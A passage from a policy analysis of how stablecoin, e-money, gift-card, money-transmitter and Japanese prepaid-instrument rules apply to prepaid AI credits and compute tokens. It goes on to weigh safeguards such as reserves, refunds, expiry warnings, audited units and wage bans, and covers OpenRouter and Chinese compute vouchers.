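The Act and the first final rule under it both take effect on January 18, 2027. The rule comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and will license stablecoin issuers that are not banks. *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026) reports that the agency announced the rule on October 21 after receiving hundreds of comments. The OCC will announce separately when companies can start to apply. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, compared the Act to the National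 Currency Act of 1863, which created the national banknotes.

The OCC's final stablecoin rule under the GENIUS Act applies to national banks and their subsidiaries, non-bank companies seeking a federal licence, and foreign issuers, among others. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), it covers reserves, redemption, capital, audits, custody and the withdrawal of an issuer's approval. The OCC will write a separate rule on money laundering and sanctions with the Treasury.

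Regulators missed Congress's July 18, 2026 deadline for finishing the rules. The Act takes effect 18 months after its passage or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. Since 120 days from the OCC's announcement is February 18, the 18-month date comes first. Jones Day's *U.S. Treasury Proposes GENIUS Act Rules for Stablecoin Issuance, Offer, and Sale* (2026) predicted this in August.

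Other agencies' rules were still proposals in the autumn. The Federal Reserve asked for comments on its own version in late September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*). The Department of the Treasury's *GENIUS Act Regulations on Payment Stablecoin Issuance, Offer, and Sale* (2026), proposed in August, covers who may issue and sell the coins. It uses the statute's definition of a payment stablecoin, so it would not bring ordinary AI credits under the Act.

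Jones Day explains that, under the Treasury's proposal, if a company accepts its own stablecoin in payment and then passes it on to someone else, that would count as a new issue. The company would need to be licensed each time, whereas a coal company could reissue its scrip freely.

Anyone who knowingly takes part in unlicensed issuance faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to five years in prison, or both. Starting July 18, 2028, the Act bars exchanges and similar businesses from selling unlicensed coins to people in the United States. Issuers with no more than $10 billion outstanding may choose state rather than federal supervision if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones.

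### Europe's rule of redemption at par

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. Its e-money token category covers crypto-assets that purport to keep a stable value by reference to one official currency. Only a bank or a licensed e-money institution may issue these tokens, and it may not pay interest on them. Holders can redeem them at par at any time, normally without a fee. The issuer must keep at least 30% of the money it receives in separate bank accounts and put the rest in safe, liquid assets.

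Under MiCA, what the issuer claims about a unit's value can create a duty to pay cash, whereas the American Act covers units whose issuer already has that duty. If a transferable token always bought €1 of computing, a European regulator could decide that it purports to be worth €1 and order the company to redeem it for that amount. The company would reply that the token is a way of buying a service and that its market price may move. The outcome would probably depend on how the company marketed the token.

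A utility token, which MiCA defines as one intended only to give access to something its issuer supplies, faces much lighter rules. The seller normally has to publish a disclosure document, called a white paper, and give ordinary buyers 14 days to cancel. Neither duty applies when the token is free, when it gives access to a service that already exists, or when holders can spend it only within a limited network of merchants that have contracts with the seller. A seller relying on the limited-network exemption must notify its regulator once its sales exceed €1 million in twelve months.

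Venice appears to qualify for a white paper exemption because DIEM gives access to an existing service, but the exemption may be of little use because DIEM trades on exchanges. The exemptions do not apply when the seller has announced that it will seek a listing on a trading platform, and listing has its own white paper requirement.

Ordinary AI credits, such as a prepaid API balance, fall outside MiCA altogether because only the issuer accepts them and holders have no technical means of transferring them. MiCA's preamble excludes such units and gives loyalty points as an example.

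### Gift cards and money transmitters in the United States

American law on closed-loop units developed around gift cards. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, money on a gift card must remain valid for at least five years after purchase or the last reload. The issuer can charge an inactivity fee only after a year without use, and no more than once a month.

AI credits usually expire after one year. Most fall outside the five-year rule, which covers only cards, codes and similar devices that a company issues to consumers in a specified amount, mainly for personal or household use. The rule also excludes promotional cards and reloadable cards that the seller does not market as gifts. A developer's API balance is not covered because it is not mainly for personal use. An individual's ChatGPT credits are for personal use, but most are excluded because they are reloadable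 and OpenAI sells them as usage rather than as gifts.

OpenAI's newer products are more exposed to these rules. Its retail gift cards are ordinary store gift cards, so the five-year minimum should apply. The ChatGPT credits sold as gifts also look like gift certificates. If OpenAI applied its standard one-year expiry to those credits, it would need to explain why the rule didn't cover them. It might argue that a number of credits is not a specified amount, but that argument is weaker if the customer sees a dollar price and a matching value when buying.

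States add their own rules. California bans expiry dates on most gift certificates and lets holders of small balances ask for cash. These rules would cover a usage balance only if a state court accepted that it is a gift certificate, which is doubtful when customers buy it for themselves.

Under money-transmitter law, companies that hold or move money for other people must register with the federal government and get a licence in almost every state. States normally also require them to hold safe assets against what they owe customers. A company that takes advance payment for its own service isn't moving money for anyone else. The model law that many states have adopted explicitly excludes "closed loop stored value", which holders can redeem only for goods or services from the issuer, its affiliates or its franchisees. A unit still counts as closed-loop under the model law if another law,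 such as California's, requires the issuer to redeem it for cash.

The federal exemption for closed-loop prepaid products is narrower, applying only if no more than $2,000 can be loaded on one device in a day. That limit was designed with gift cards and money laundering in mind, and a company that buys $10,000 of API credits at once exceeds it. The provider's better defence is that it sold its own service in advance, and federal rules do not treat the ordinary sale of a service as money transmission.

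A tradable token weakens that defence. The Treasury's financial-crimes bureau has held since 2013 that companies can be money transmitters if they issue and redeem "convertible virtual currency", meaning units that have a value in real money or stand in for it. DIEM has a market price in dollars, but whether Venice would count as a money transmitter depends on details such as whether it transfers tokens between people or only releases and retires them.

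### Limited networks in Europe and deposits in Japan

European law defines e-money as stored value that someone other than the issuer accepts. A credit that works only with its issuer is therefore not e-money, and the issuer needs no licence to sell it. EU payment law also excludes cards and similar instruments that work only on the issuer's premises, within a limited network of merchants, or for a very limited range of goods. An issuer that relies on this exclusion must notify the regulator when payments exceed €1 million in a year, and the regulator can decide that the network is not limited.

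This second step would matter if an AI provider let customers spend credits on other companies' software through its marketplace. Suppose a customer spends $100 of credits on an outside developer's agent and the provider passes $70 to the developer, as Facebook did with game makers. The provider could buy the agent's work and resell it as its own, which would support the argument that credits still buy only its service. But if the developer is the seller, somebody other than the issuer is accepting the credits. The provider would then have to persuade regulators that its marketplace was a limited network, which gets harder as the marketplace grows.

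Japan's Payment Services Act covers "prepaid payment instruments", including those that only the issuer accepts. If such an issuer has more than ¥10 million of unused balances (well under $100,000) on the last day of March or September, it has to notify the authorities and set aside at least half of the total. It can lodge the money with a government office or arrange a bank guarantee or trust. If the issuer fails, customers have first claim on the deposit.

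The failed provider in the earlier example owed customers $100 million and had $40 million left for unsecured claims of $2 billion. If half of the customers' money had been on deposit, they would have shared $50 million straight away and then received about 2 cents on each dollar still owed. In total, they would have recovered about 51 cents on the dollar instead of 2.

The main exemptions for AI credits cover units valid for six months or less and units that customers can use only in business dealings. Free units also fall outside the rules because the issuer received nothing for them. One-year credits do not qualify for the six-month exemption, so issuers have a reason to shorten the life of their credits. This leaves customers worse off in the ordinary case where the issuer survives.

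### Four cases

This table applies each set of rules to four typical holders. The Japanese row assumes that the provider sells the units in Japan and that its unused balances exceed the threshold.

| Rules | Developer's prepaid credit | Consumer's ChatGPT credit | Start-up's grant | Compute token (DIEM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIUS Act | No. Not on a blockchain or payable in cash | No. Venice never has to pay cash |
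| MiCA | No. Holders cannot transfer it | No. Holders cannot transfer it | Yes, probably as a utility token |
| US five-year gift-card rule | No. Business use, reloadable | Usually no. Probably yes if sold as a gift | No. Business use, usually promotional | Probably not. Not a gift card in a specified amount |
| US money-transmitter rules | Exempt. Buys only the issuer's service | Exempt. Buys only the issuer's service | Unclear. Holders can sell it for money |
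| EU e-money rules | No. Only the issuer accepts it | No. Only the issuer accepts it | Probably not, while its price floats |
| Japan's deposit rule | Yes, unless restricted to business use | Yes | No if free. Unclear if paid for in shares | Probably not. Likely to be a crypto-asset instead |

When a cloud company gives a start-up free credits, it takes no money, so there is nothing for a prepayment law to protect. OpenAI's offer to Y Combinator's start-ups was different, because each founder would have given a right to shares in exchange for $2 million of tokens, which is economically a large prepayment. But the start-up would be a business buying a service for its own use, and outside Japan none of these rules would give it more protection than a free grant. Even in Japan, the exemption for business use might apply.

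Consumers are the best protected, but mostly because of how they happened to buy the credit. A $50 OpenAI gift card given to a friend must last at least five years, while $50 added to the buyer's own account probably lasts one.

### The clauses that matter

Several clauses in the providers' terms help keep credits outside stablecoin and prepaid-value rules. OpenAI states that customers cannot redeem or exchange credits "for any sum of money or monetary value", except where the law requires it. The GENIUS Act uses the same phrase, "monetary value", for what a stablecoin issuer must pay. A credit with no right to cash cannot be a payment stablecoin, and it fits the American definition of closed-loop value. The limit on using credits outside the service they were issued for also supports the closed-loop exemption. The ban on transfers keeps credits outside the European rules.

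Anthropic's ban on refunds is stricter, with no exception for refunds required by law, although a contract cannot override mandatory consumer law. Anthropic also offers a "Balance Maintenance Service", which tops up a customer's credits whenever they fall to a chosen level. This makes the credits clearly reloadable, which helps to distinguish them from gift cards.

Labels matter much less, including both companies' statements that credits are not currency. A regulator would look at what holders can do with the credits and what the issuer owes them. If OpenAI let customers pay one another in credits, saying that the credits are not currency would not help it avoid these rules.

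The expiry clause brings providers closer to regulation because it is the only one of these terms that the gift-card rule directly limits, and because a one-year life is long enough to meet the duration threshold in Japan's deposit rule.

These clauses give the provider a legal reason to keep the loop closed, besides protecting its bulk discounts and breakage. If OpenAI let verified customers sell credits to one another, as suggested on its developer forum, it or a partner would take money from one customer and pay it to another, which may require a money-transmitter licence. A general right to cash out would also undermine the closed-loop exemption. A provider that gave customers more rights over their credits would therefore take on more regulation.

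### Rulings on expiry

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether an AI provider may cancel prepaid credits after a year. The closest rulings come from an appeal court in Munich, which in 2006 struck down a mobile phone company's term cancelling unused prepaid credit about a year after purchase, and in 2008 rejected Amazon's one-year limit on gift vouchers. In both cases the court found that the term put consumers at an unreasonable disadvantage.

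Prepaid phone credit is very similar to a usage balance. The customer pays in money, the company deducts charges as the customer uses the network, and the company has already been paid even if the customer is slow to use the credit. A German consumer with expired ChatGPT credits could reasonably cite that case. A business customer would have a harder time, since courts generally expect companies to read what they sign. American courts have been more willing to enforce expiry terms, as the airline cases show, although AI providers lack the airlines' special protection from state law.

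### Whether the gap matters

The first argument for leaving AI credits alone is that most balances are small and short-lived, so most customers' expected losses are no more than a few dollars a year. Gyms, theatres and software companies take money in advance without holding reserves. A full-reserve rule for AI credits would protect a $10 top-up more strictly than a $900 plane ticket. Stablecoin rules exist partly because a failed coin could disrupt payments between people who never dealt with the issuer, whereas the failure of a closed loop mostly hurts the issuer's own customers. Licensing is also expensive, and would burden a small AI company more than OpenAI.

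Those arguments are strong for most of today's credits but weaker for a very large issuer, because the American exemptions depend on what a unit can buy, not on how much the issuer owes. They treat a company with $1 million of unspent credits the same as one with $10 billion. Starbucks holds its $1.7 billion float without the reserve that a stablecoin issuer would need. Supporters of the exemption can answer that Starbucks customers have not suffered for it, but losing a Starbucks balance does not force customers to stop work, as losing AI credits could for a business that depends on them.

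Japan regulates closed loops without treating them as banks. It has long applied a deposit rule to units that only the issuer accepts, but it exempts the smallest issuers. The rule is a compromise, since customers of a failed issuer can still lose almost half of their money.

Even so, most of these rules, if extended to AI credits, would not protect holders from price increases, which are one of their main risks. Suppose a consumer has a $100 gift card for an AI service, and the provider doubles its prices in the second year. The five-year rule keeps the $100 from expiring, but the money now buys half as much. A deposit like Japan's would not help either, because the provider hasn't failed. But a holder with a MiCA-style right to redeem at par could take the $100 back and spend it with another provider.

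## Safeguards matched to each harm, and what they cost

Existing law leaves most AI credits unregulated, so stronger protection would have to come from new rules or from the providers' own terms. A hypothetical dominant provider can illustrate the cost. It sells $1 billion of credits a month, and customers spend them after two months on average, so it owes $2 billion of service at any time. About 1% of the credits it sells, or $120 million a year, expire unspent. Its capital costs 12% a year, and Treasury bills pay 4%. All these figures are assumptions.

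| Safeguard | Harm it removes | Cost to the provider | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated reserve | Losing the balance when the provider fails | $160 million a year for full backing, $80 million for half | Sell part of each purchase as a "free" bonus |
| Cash refunds | Overbuying, and staying only to use up a balance | $120 million a year | Pay the refund in more credits |
| Longer expiry with warnings | Losing credits through delay or forgetting | Perhaps $60 million a year | Charge inactivity fees |
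| Notice before price rises | Devaluation of credits already bought | Up to $400 million of revenue per 20% rise | Change the tokenizer instead of the price |
| Published, auditable unit | Hidden repricing | Under $1 million a year | Recognise the auditor's requests and treat them better |
| Credits usable with other providers | Lock-in through the balance | Float and breakage, while customers pay a fee | Keep the best models for direct customers |
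| Ban on replacing wages | Pay that is good in only one place | Almost nothing | Offer new staff a lower salary plus a token "perk" |

### Setting money aside

A reserve protects customers if the provider fails. The provider puts money into a trust that its other creditors cannot touch, and the trustee buys Treasury bills with it. That money can no longer pay for chips, so the provider has to raise the same amount elsewhere:

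yearly cost = reserve × (cost of capital − Treasury bill yield)

Full backing costs $2 billion × (12% − 4%) = $160 million a year, or 1.3% of sales. Half backing costs $80 million. Most of this cost comes from customers who spend their credits slowly. A $10 top-up spent evenly over a month adds about 3 cents, while a $1 million purchase spent evenly over a year adds $40,000, or 4%.

In the earlier example of a failed provider, customers recovered 2 cents on the dollar without a reserve and about 51 cents with half backing. If the provider has a 2% chance of failing each year, full backing saves customers an average of $39 million a year and half backing saves about $20 million. Either reserve costs roughly four times what it saves. A reserve saves more than it costs only when the yearly chance of failure is above about 8%, although a customer who can't absorb a sudden loss might want one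 even at a lower risk.

The $160 million figure is probably too high, because investors should accept a lower return on the part of a company that consists of Treasury bills. For a company with plenty of spare cash, the cost is close to zero. Anthropic could move $2 billion of its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments into a trust and earn about the same interest. A reserve rule would therefore be hardest on small issuers that are short of money, which are also the most likely to fail.

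Reserves also leave the provider less money to pay for discounts. Customers' $2 billion in prepaid credits saves the provider $240 million a year in capital costs, enough for an average bonus of 2% on everything it sells. If it had to hold the full $2 billion in reserve, it would earn only $80 million in interest, enough for a 0.7% bonus. Customers who spend their credits within days would lose most of the bonus in return for protection they hardly need.

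Japan's half-backing rule shows how issuers could avoid such a scheme. The deposit depends on the unused balance on just two dates, March 31 and September 30 (Rockstar Games, *Latest information on the Payment Services Act for Japanese customers*, 2024). An issuer could hold its big sales in April and October, let balances run down before the next date, and deposit much less than half of its usual balance. Free units are exempt, so an issuer could also halve its deposit by selling a $100 package as $50 of paid credit and $50 of bonus. A better rule would measure the average daily balance and count bonus credits that come with a purchase.

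### Refunds and expiry

A right to a refund lets customers who overbought get their money back and customers who dislike a price rise leave at once. The refund would have to be based on what the customer paid, or someone who received a 10% bonus on a $10,000 purchase could collect $11,000 the next day. The provider would need a record of each purchase showing the remaining amount, the expiry date and whether the customer qualifies for a refund, much like the records *TokenBank* proposes for prepaid balances.

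If it offered refunds, the imaginary provider would lose up to $120 million a year of breakage. It would also face a new kind of run, because even customers who don't need a model for anything could ask for cash. If holders of 30% of the balance asked in one week, the provider would need $600 million, and customers who suspected it didn't have the money would hurry to be first. Refunds are therefore risky without a reserve, and providing both would cost about $280 million a year.

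Refunds also make a credit legally more like money. Japan in principle bars issuers from refunding prepaid units, according to Mondaq (2023), and this is why selling the units does not count as a money-transfer business. Money-transfer firms must secure the full amount they owe, while prepaid issuers must secure half. An issuer in Japan that cashed out any customer on request could therefore have to pay for full backing. In American states that follow the model law on money transmitters, a provider that offered refunds voluntarily might need a licence, but the states could require refunds without creating that need.

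Some providers already offer limited refunds, which are cheaper than a general refund right. OpenRouter, the model marketplace, refunds unused credits if the customer asks within 24 hours, but keeps its fee. This helps a customer who typed an extra zero but not one who overestimated a year's needs. Google refunds the balance when a customer moves to paying in arrears. Under Google's terms, prepaid credits do not count towards a minimum spending commitment, so without the refund, a customer who signed such a contract would have to use up the old credits on top of the new minimum. A refund right could also apply only when the provider raises a price or withdraws a model. This would cost almost nothing while prices are falling and would protect customers when they need it.

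A provider could evade any refund rule by issuing refunds in credits. TokenBank compensates customers for some service failures with billing credits, which are useless to anyone who wants to leave because they have value only if the customer uses the service again.

Longer expiry is a milder remedy, but warning customers before their credits lapse does more good for less money. Suppose the provider emails customers two months before expiry and again two weeks before, and they then use half of the $120 million in credits they would have lost each year. The provider loses $60 million a year if those credits replace new purchases, and much less if customers use them for extra work. Extending the life of a credit from one year to five helps customers who would have come back late, but it also exposes them to the risk of the provider failing for longer. At 2% a year, the chance of failure over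 five years is almost 10%. Four more years of unspent credits would also add up to $480 million, and backing that in full would cost another $38 million a year, mostly for customers who have forgotten their balances.

### Notice and a unit that auditors can check

If the provider raises its prices by 20%, the $2 billion of credits already sold buys one-sixth less work. A rule could make it honour the old prices on those credits for, say, 90 days, so that they would buy work worth $2.4 billion at the new prices. The provider would give up as much as $400 million of revenue, but the extra computing would cost it only about $50 million, at 15 cents per dollar of sales at the old prices.

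The protection should cover only credits that customers held when the provider announced the change. If it covered later purchases, customers could stock up before the deadline. A company that bought a year's supply would save a sixth of its bill, far more than the interest it would lose by paying early, and the provider's float would grow sharply just as it tried to raise its prices. For the same reason, an AI company would find it hard to operate under a rule that required a year's notice, like the one the Senate bill proposes for airline miles.

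Advance notice also delays price rises that serve a purpose. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) describes higher prices as a way to ration scarce computing power. A provider that couldn't raise prices during a shortage would probably tighten usage limits instead, and customers with credits would wait longer for the same work.

A notice rule that covers only the price list is easy to evade, because the provider could leave its prices alone and introduce a tokenizer that produces 20% more tokens from the same text. The rule should therefore cover the cost of a fixed set of tasks, which an auditor runs before and after each change. Running 1,000 tasks like the 28.8-cent report summary costs $288. Weekly runs on ten models would cost about $150,000 a year, plus the auditor's time. The provider could try to recognise the test requests and treat them differently, so the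 auditor would have to send them from ordinary accounts and regularly replace some of the tasks. This is the most useful of the seven safeguards for its cost, because without it customers can't tell whether the provider is keeping its other promises about price.

### Keeping credits out of wages

A ban on replacing wages with credits would require employers to pay all agreed wages in money and allow credits only as an extra. It would cost the provider very little, because most staff token budgets are work tools and would be unaffected. Some workers would lose a choice they might have wanted, such as trading $5,000 of salary for $8,000 of computing they could use at home.

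The ban works best for people who already have a contract. An employer could not move $30,000 of an engineer's $300,000 salary into credits, but it could offer the next engineer $270,000 and a $30,000 token allowance. A law cannot easily stop that without setting engineers' salaries, but it can require job advertisements to state cash pay separately, so that applicants compare $270,000 with $300,000. The law would also need to stop employers from making staff buy their own AI for work, since that reduces real pay without changing the salary.

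### One balance for many providers

Since 2023, OpenRouter has offered customers a single dollar balance that they keep when they change provider. Each request reduces the balance by the model maker's listed price. In August 2026, OpenRouter reported processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies (OpenRouter, 2026).

OpenRouter makes its money by charging a fee when customers buy credits. OpenRouter's *Pricing* lists the fee as 5.5% on the standard plan and 8% on the business plan, with a minimum of 80 cents. A $5 purchase therefore costs 16% extra, and on the standard plan the minimum stops applying at about $14.50. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, charges 5% for a similar service. On a $100 purchase, a card processor that charged 2.9% plus 30 cents would take a little over $3 of OpenRouter's $5.50.

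The company in the lock-in example spent $2,000 a month and lost $1,000 by using up a stranded $4,000 balance before it moved. Buying through OpenRouter on the standard plan would have avoided that loss, but the fee would come to $1,320 a year. If the company changes provider only once every few years, it would pay more in fees than it saves. The fee makes more sense for a company that uses several models every day, since OpenRouter also saves it from managing separate accounts and formats.

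OpenRouter customers can avoid the fee by connecting their own accounts with the model makers. On the standard and business plans, OpenRouter then charges nothing on the first $25,000 of usage a month and 5% on usage above that. But the model makers bill these customers directly, so a customer who prepays them is back to holding a separate balance with each.

The shared balance also moves the risk instead of removing it, because OpenRouter now owes service to the customer and has to pay the model makers as the customer spends. Its terms resemble the model makers': it reserves the right to cancel credits after a year, customers who delete their accounts lose the balance, and if a model maker raises its price, existing credits are charged at the new rate. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service, reports that OpenRouter's promotional credits are also non-transferable and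 have no cash value.

Stripe, the payments company, agreed in August to buy OpenRouter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Stripe reportedly acquires OpenRouter, the AI model router, for over $7bn*, describes the deal as a bet that the lasting money in AI is in metering and billing. OpenRouter promised that no parent company would influence where it sends requests. Customers would have trouble enforcing this public pledge, but they can leave easily because most of what they build works with other services. If most AI spending passed through one such company, regulators would have to ask it the same questions about reserves and refunds.

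Model makers could instead accept one another's credits. They would need a clearing body, as the Swedish and New England banks did, to settle what each owed. Suppose three companies sell common credits and do this much work in a month:

| Company | Credits sold | Work done for holders | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $700 million | $600 million | Pays $100 million |
| B | $200 million | $250 million | Receives $50 million |
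| C | $100 million | $150 million | Receives $50 million |

Company A could not sell credits at a 10% discount for long. Customers would buy a dollar of credit from A for 90 cents and spend it with B, leaving A owing B the full dollar. The members would have to ban discounts or make the seller bear the loss, and a ban would end one form of price competition. They would also need collateral, since B and C would lose money if A failed before settling.

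Company A would still hold the float on 70% of the credits. If membership and compliance cost $5 million a year, they would take 0.06% of A's sales and 0.4% of C's, but half the sales of a start-up that sells $10 million a year. The largest companies would probably write the rules, and the clearing body would give them a detailed view of one another's business. Common credits could therefore make it harder for a new provider to enter the market, even while weakening each provider's hold on its customers.

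A very large company can also create a common unit on its own. China Telecom began trial sales of token packages on May 17, 2026, and was the first Chinese telecom operator to do so at group level (World Internet Conference, 2026). *Token套餐化,推动中国AI普惠*, an opinion piece by Chen on the launch, compares the packages to mobile data plans and praises the single price for all models because ordinary users don't have to choose between them. But models differ greatly in cost, so a single price makes people who use cheap models subsidise those who use expensive ones, unless the operator limits the expensive models or quietly favours the cheap ones.

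### Compute vouchers in China

Chinese cities offer a different kind of common credit, funded by taxpayers. Their vouchers pay part of a company's bill for computing or AI models. Because customers do not pay in advance, they would not lose a prepaid balance if a provider failed, and no provider earns float or breakage.

Shanghai reimburses companies for part of what they have already spent. The 2026 notice from the city's Commission of Economy and Informatization covers three vouchers, for rented computing, the use of AI models, and training data. Applications open four times a year. A company must buy from suppliers it has no ties to, which stops an AI developer from claiming the subsidy on bills from its own subsidiary. It may not claim other city money for the same spending, and it must repay the subsidy if inspectors find a breach. An accountant checks contracts, bank receipts and the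 number of tokens used with each supplier. For rented chips, the company also lists every job with start and end times that match its computer logs to the second. These checks show that the company bought and used the service, but not that the supplier counted tokens fairly.

Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026) describes a system on JD Cloud that immediately subtracts a subsidy of up to 65% whenever a company uses a model. The platform offers commercial and open models under one bill, so customers can change models without losing the subsidy. They can't use the subsidy on another platform, and only companies operating in E-Town, a Beijing development zone, qualify.

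Subsidies typically have local limits, and the amounts vary. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports subsidies of up to 80% of rental fees for some small firms. *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) reports that Beijing will pay an eligible company up to 5 million yuan towards its use of tokens, while Yangzhou, a smaller city, pays at most 500,000 yuan per applicant from a yearly total of 10 million, enough for twenty companies at the maximum.

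TMTPost's *当算力变成消费券* finds that the vouchers generally work only on designated local platforms, and that holders cannot cash or trade them. The vouchers therefore replace lock-in to one model maker with lock-in to one city's platform. Small teams often receive no vouchers. In one Wuhan district, a company needed at least 5 million yuan of revenue the previous year or 20 employees to apply for a computing voucher. Other teams receive vouchers for renting chips, though they spend nearly all their money on tokens.

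The subsidies also tempt cities to compete. Wang, Zhu and Lu (2026), in *害怕被落下就盲目跟风、需求不大也要上?*, an investigation for the state magazine *Outlook*, found that one manufacturing city had copied its neighbours' scheme and could not give away some of its vouchers. One official worried about companies that open a local branch just to collect the subsidy. A city can decide that cheaper AI for young companies is worth this waste, but vouchers are a poor substitute for rules on private credits because they protect customers with subsidies that end when the budget runs out.

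### The case for leaving credits alone

Competition already provides much of the protection these safeguards would. OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 let customers get more work from dollar credits they had already bought. Chang reports that in China, DeepSeek cut the price of its main model, V4-Pro, by 75% in May. Many businesses pay two or more providers, and *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a growing number of firms that help companies avoid depending on a single model maker. A provider that devalued its credits now would quickly lose customers.

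Most balances are also small. Sacra reports that just over 11,900 large customers supplied $26.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, or 74%, and that about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The large customers spent an average of about $2.2 million each and can negotiate their own terms. The average small customer spent roughly $230. A small customer who always held a month's worth of credit would have a balance of about $19, and a 2% yearly chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of 38 cents a year. Safeguards that added even 1% to every bill would cost that customer $2.30 a year, about six times the expected loss.

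This is a good argument against full reserves for today's credits, but a weaker one against measures such as expiry warnings and audits of the unit, which would cost far less than 1%. Price cuts protect customers, but The Business Times notes that they also lock customers in and build market share, which fits Klemperer's theory that firms offer bargains first and charge high prices later. The argument depends on four conditions that could change.

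Market share alone is a poor trigger for compulsory safeguards. Anthropic already has 55% of business spending on APIs by Menlo Ventures' count, yet many of its contracts let customers leave with little notice. A better test is whether a provider with more than half of the market raises its prices and keeps its customers for a year while rivals charge less and have spare capacity. If so, competition is no longer protecting credit holders, and notice, the audited unit and a right to a refund after price rises should become compulsory.

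How much a balance matters depends on the issuer's cash and the customer's needs. A debt of $2 billion is trivial for a company with $132 billion in the bank and dangerous for one with $3 billion. Requiring an issuer to back half its unspent credits would be reasonable once they exceeded, say, a quarter of its cash and short-term investments, with an exemption for very small issuers like the one in Japan. The exact fraction is a matter of judgement, but a ratio like this would cover weak companies without burdening strong ones. A business that holds more than about three months' spending with one provider can't easily walk away from a bad decision, and refunds would help it most.

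The argument fails at any size when workers are paid in tokens. Competition among AI companies doesn't help a worker whose employer chose the provider, and falling prices don't let that worker pay rent with tokens. Only competition among employers helps, and in coal mining it was much weaker between districts than within them. The ban on replacing wages with tokens therefore needs no size threshold.

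Circulation also changes who bears the risk. A web designer who accepts credits from a client may never have compared AI providers or read the terms, and she wants to pay her own bills with them. The issuer should hold full reserves and redeem at par once other businesses start accepting its credits as payment, or once people other than the original buyers redeem more than perhaps 10% of them. It should do this even at a cost of $160 million a year, because its customers would be using the credits as money.
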